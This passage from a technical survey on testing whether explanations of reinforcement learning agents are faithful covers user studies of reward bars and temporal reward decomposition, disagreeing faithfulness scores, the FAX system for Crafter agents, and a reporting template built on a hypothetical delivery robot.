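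This avoids the assumption that every response has a high reward. But Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many different rewards can produce the same policy, so the features summarise how the model changed and may not match anything in the reward that changed it. The researchers also trained the model further with a penalty on the suspect features, which cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. To find out whether the original reward model had taught the refusals by rewarding the same features, someone would have to remove the features from that reward and train again.

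## Judge user studies and faithfulness scores

Researchers usually support an explanation of a trained agent with a study of how people respond to it or with an automatic score, and rarely with interventions like those in the last four sections. Even user studies are uncommon. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, of which only 16 included a user study.

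A user study measures how an explanation affects its reader, not whether the explanation is faithful, which depends on what caused the agent's choice. A building manager could understand the sentence "it turned to avoid a collision", find it helpful and remember it, even if the robot had turned because of a yellow stripe.

### What people learn from reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested 124 people with no training in AI. The researchers built a simple strategy game in which the agent repeatedly chose which quarter of the map to attack. One group saw only the game and the agent's moves. A second group also saw reward bars, which showed the agent's component values for six types of reward. A third saw saliency maps instead of the bars, and a fourth saw both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's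 target before seeing its move and the explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers graded these descriptions.

The group with both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers combined the groups, seeing reward bars improved the descriptions (p = 0.012), while the evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). Participants' predictions didn't improve over the session. At three decisions, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. At another decision, everyone who saw only the reward bars predicted wrongly.

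This agent was designed to choose the action with the highest total, so the bars showed numbers it used, however badly the participants did. The grading may also have favoured the bars. Participants earned credit for writing that the agent maximises its score, and the researchers had introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. Of the 46 people who mentioned this goal, 36 had seen the bars.

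Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed a fault in the agent. It expected heavy penalties for damaging its own side even when it attacked enemies, yet once trained it appeared never to attack a friendly unit if it had another option. Anderson and colleagues traced the error to the learning rule, SARSA, whose values include the penalties from random exploration. Finding the error is useful for debugging, but it doesn't show that the error changed any decision, since an equal error for every target would leave their ranking unchanged.

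Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked people to work out agents' priorities. They trained four driving agents and three Pac-Man agents with different weights on the reward components. Participants compared two components at a time and chose which one the agent prioritized, or neither. Some saw reward bars with still images, and others saw short videos without bars. The scenes came from random sampling or from HIGHLIGHTS, which picks states where the choice of action matters most. After screening, the study had 127 participants for driving and 159 for Pac-Man.

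Reward bars improved accuracy with randomly sampled scenes in both driving (p = 0.014) and Pac-Man (p < 0.001). HIGHLIGHTS without bars helped only in Pac-Man (p = 0.002). Adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars made no significant difference overall, though it may have helped when an agent's priorities were close in value. For a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, the success rate was 55% with both, 44% with bars alone, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS alone and 18% with neither.

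In the Pac-Man study, Septon and colleagues decided what each agent preferred by observing its Q-values and actions over several games. The bars display those Q-values, so participants who saw them had some of the information used to set the correct answers. This weakens the result, and the researchers acknowledge that reward decomposition may have been "too suited" to the task.

They also write that the component values reflect the agent's "true decision-making policy". This is partly right, because their agents chose actions by adding these values. But they trained the agents with HRA, so the bars may show predicted rewards that the agent will never collect, like the gold in Cliffworld.

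### What people prefer

Nashed and colleagues, who built the causal graphs of planning agents described earlier, ran two studies of simulated highway driving with about 200 participants each. In one, participants watched three clips of a car and ranked seven explanations for each clip by how well they would help someone understand the car's behaviour. Four explanations came from the researchers' causal method and three from older heuristic methods. People preferred the causal version to the heuristic one whether the explanations cited features of the situation, rewards or transition probabilities (p < 0.0001). *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022), an earlier version of the work, reported the same pattern.

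One pair of explanations shows how little participants' preferences reveal about causes. In the heuristic method's explanation, the car moved right because it was in the left lane. The causal method's explanation added that the car was two seconds from a collision in that lane and that the right lane was empty. People would prefer the second explanation, but perhaps only because it is more detailed. The researchers also put "because" into every explanation, including those from methods that don't claim to find causes. Participants had no way to check which explanations were true.

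The better evidence for the causal explanations comes from the car's policy, which was computed from a known model, so the researchers could change a variable and work out what the car would do. They say their studies mainly measured the quality of explanations and people's satisfaction with them, and they leave tests of how well users understand the agent for future work.

### Can people identify the agent's goal?

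The study by Towers and colleagues had an objective test and used *temporal reward decomposition*, which splits a Q-value by when rewards arrive instead of by what they are for. The agent's network outputs a list $q_0,\dots,q_N$. The first N entries are the expected discounted rewards at each of the next N steps, and the last entry covers all later rewards. The entries add up to the Q-value for the same reason that component values do.

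Towers and colleagues illustrate this with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With γ = 0.95, the two lists are

$$\text{up: }[0,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,3.26]\qquad\text{down: }[0,\,0.95,\,0.90,\,0.86,\,0.81]$$

The totals are close, 3.26 and 3.52, but the lists show that one route offers a single late reward and the other a steady supply. To learn the list, the network uses a separate target for each entry:

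$$q_0(s,a)\leftarrow r_0,\qquad q_i(s,a)\leftarrow\gamma\,q_{i-1}(s',a')\ \ (0<i<N),\qquad q_N(s,a)\leftarrow\gamma\big[q_{N-1}(s',a')+q_N(s',a')\big]$$

Here a′ is the action with the highest total in the next state s′. The middle rule works because a reward that is five steps away now will be four steps away after the next step. For long tasks, each entry can cover several steps, which keeps the list short but makes the timing less precise.

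For the user study, the researchers trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. They showed 100 participants explanations of these agents and asked which of the four goals each agent was pursuing. Each participant answered four questions for each of four explanation methods. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants also rated each method from 1 to 5.

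| What participants saw | Correct | Ease of identifying the goal | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Summary of expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

People rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the video, although with it they did barely better than guessing. They rated the reward summaries lowest, although these had the second-highest accuracy. Confidence was no better a guide, since people who were "very confident" about an answer based on the next action were right only 21% of the time. Septon and colleagues also found that the reward bars improved accuracy without a matching rise in satisfaction or confidence. A high rating is therefore poor evidence even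 that people have understood an agent.

The 34.9% for reward summaries also overstates how well they worked. Participants identified the agent that wanted to lose a life 50.5% of the time, but averaged about 30% for the other three goals. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus signs. The summaries show when rewards will arrive but not what they are for, so a point for a dot looks the same as a point for a ghost. Splitting rewards by both time and component might help, though this study didn't test it.

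A more basic problem is that the study treats the reward used in training as the agent's true goal, which is the assumption in question when a policy is imperfectly trained. Suppose the agent trained to eat dots had learned to circle a safe part of the maze that usually contains dots. A faithful explanation might lead people to answer "survive", and the researchers would mark that answer wrong. They noticed that their agents sometimes made poor moves, and they suggest longer training. That may reduce such mistakes, but the CoinRun agents played well in training and still ignored the coin when it was moved.

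A user study could test faithfulness better if it included false explanations. For the delivery robot, researchers could tell some participants that it turns because of people and others that it turns because of yellow stripes. Both groups would then predict what it does at junctions with people but no stripe, and at junctions with a stripe but no people. If the robot responds to stripes, the second group should predict better, even if both groups find their explanations equally satisfying. This would test which feature of the scene the robot responds to, but not whether that feature affects its turns through a collision estimate.

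### Faithfulness scores can disagree

An automatic score doesn't depend on what people happen to like, but someone still has to decide what it measures. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares scores for explanations that identify important input features. *Infidelity* measures how badly the importance values predict the change in a model's output when the input changes. *Sufficiency* measures how much of the output is lost when only the identified features remain, and *comprehensiveness* measures how much is lost when those features are removed.

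They constructed a model with four input features and an output of 20, then scored three explanations of that output:

| Two features ranked highest | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each score ranks a different explanation first, even though there is no measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues break such scores into three choices: which inputs to compare, how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the results. Each choice can change the ranking of explanations for the delivery robot too.

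The choice of comparison mattered in an earlier example, where removing either component left the turn unchanged but inserting that component's empty-corridor values reversed it. The choice of measure also matters. Removing battery costs changes the detour's lead by 2 points but doesn't change the robot's action, so battery has some importance if we measure the lead and none if we count changed actions.

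Averaging alone can reverse the ranking of two explanations. In another constructed case, the corridor is crowded on 20% of visits. Removing the people lowers the chance of a detour by 60 percentage points on those visits and has no effect on the others, for an average of 12 points. Removing a yellow stripe lowers that chance by 15 points on every visit. "It turns for stripes" therefore scores higher over all visits, although "it turns for people" scores much higher on crowded ones. A manager asking about a turn in a crowded corridor needs the comparison from crowded visits.

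Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" doesn't specify these choices, so the purpose of the explanation has to justify them. Their main example is the notice in which American lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. A procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo picks the reasons with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The first two factors get Shapley values of 2 each, so a notice with two reasons omits both. These values divide the total correctly, but they don't show what the applicant should fix first, because correcting either omitted factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice.

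Deciding which reading of "because" an explanation uses settles many of these choices. But the scores in this framework only compare a model's outputs for different inputs, so two robots with identical outputs would get identical scores even if only one predicted collisions internally. None of these scores can therefore establish the foresight reading.

Causal explanations also depend on which measure is used. Nashed and colleagues compared two definitions of causal responsibility with Shapley values at 60 random states in each of four environments. The lists of top causes differed by about 10% to 20% on average.

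### Checking explanations of Crafter agents

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built Faithful Agentic XAI (FAX), a system that tests an explanation before showing it to the user. A language model drafts an explanation and splits it into claims. It then edits the agent's inputs and reruns the agent to check whether the action changes as each claim implies. For example, if the draft says that an agent made a stone pickaxe to get iron, the system can remove the iron from the scene. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, the system deletes or rewrites the claim.

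The benchmark used to test FAX has 41 questions about three agents that play Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. In training, one agent was rewarded for finding diamonds, another was rewarded for collecting items, and the third was penalised for attacking monsters. To score an answer, the same language model that FAX runs on uses it to write five predictions, each giving a change to the scene and the action the agent would then take. A program runs the agent on each changed scene, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

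FAX scored 0.46, compared with 0.20 for the best alternative, a dashboard of outputs from standard explanation tools. Without the tests, FAX scored 0.17, although its text was rated 0.99 for fluency. In a separate comparison that started from identical drafts, testing the claims raised the score by 0.22 more than asking the model to reflect on its draft (95% interval 0.16 to 0.28). This is good evidence that checking claims against the agent helps and that fluency does not indicate faithfulness.

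FAX stayed in first place when a smaller language model wrote the predictions, but its score fell from 0.46 to 0.28. The order below it changed. The free-form agent, which used the tools without a fixed procedure, scored 0.18 with the larger model and 0.09 with the smaller one, while the fixed procedure without tests scored 0.17 and 0.16. Averaging over question types also hides large differences. The free-form agent beat the dashboard 0.34 to 0.19 on "what if" questions but lost 0.31 to 0.08 on "why" questions. These gaps are uncertain because each type has only 10 or 11 questions.

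The predictions also depend on the explanation, so the test may be easier for an answer with a few simple claims than for a more ambitious one. FAX may also have an advantage because it edits scenes with the same tool that the benchmark uses for scoring. An answer that reports the result of an edit could lead to a prediction about that same edit. In their other experiments on tables of data, the researchers gave less credit for predictions copied from the explanation, but the Crafter score gives full credit for every correct prediction. They acknowledge that a fixed set of test scenes would help and that they haven't checked the scores with human participants.

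Those other experiments show how a high score can come from general knowledge. The task was to explain models that predict outcomes such as diabetes or reoffending. Random guessing would score 0.5. A language model with no explanation tools scored 0.74, ahead of FAX at 0.70, apparently by guessing how a sensible model would behave. The researchers then retrained each model without its most important feature. The language model's score without tools fell to 0.60 in the paper's table and 0.68 in its text, while FAX scored 0.71. An explanation can therefore predict a model's behaviour well just because the model is typical.

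A claim that passes FAX's tests still has limited causal support, because editing people out of a corridor changes every internal quantity that depends on them, not just the collision estimate.

### A reporting template

A faithfulness claim should include enough detail for someone else to repeat the test and see which cases the test doesn't cover. The right-hand column is a made-up report on the delivery robot with a separate actor.

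| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Version, how it chooses actions, and any rules outside the network | Version 12; a separate actor chooses the route; emergency rule switched on but never triggered in the test |
| Claim | The action, the alternative and the reading of "because" | It took the detour instead of going straight on because its actor predicted a collision (foresight reading) |
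| Intervention | What changed, what replaced it, what stayed fixed, and the control | Swapped the actor's collision representation between matched scenes with and without a pedestrian; everything else in that layer stayed fixed; random directions as the control |
| Effect | The measure, the method of averaging and the uncertainty | Average change in the chance of a detour: +40 points when inserted (95% interval 36 to 44), −10 when removed (−13 to −7); random directions changed it by 2 points or less |
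| States covered | How the engineer chose the scenes, how many there were, and what they left out | 400 pairs drawn at random from simulated daytime trips; no night trips or wet floors |
| Assumptions | What the result depends on, and which parts the engineer checked | The representation responds to people and not stripes (checked in four types of scene); simulated pedestrians behave like real ones (not checked) |

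The effect row shows both directions, as in the earlier swap test. A fair summary for the manager would be "Predicting a collision makes this robot more likely to take the detour, but it usually turns for other reasons too."

The intervention and the source of uncertainty are different for other readings. For the training reading, the report should give the number of training runs with and without the penalty. If nobody has tried an intervention, that row should read "none", and the report should claim only what the evidence supports, such as "the detour has a lower expected collision cost". User study results belong in a separate part of the report, along with the task and the source of the correct answers.
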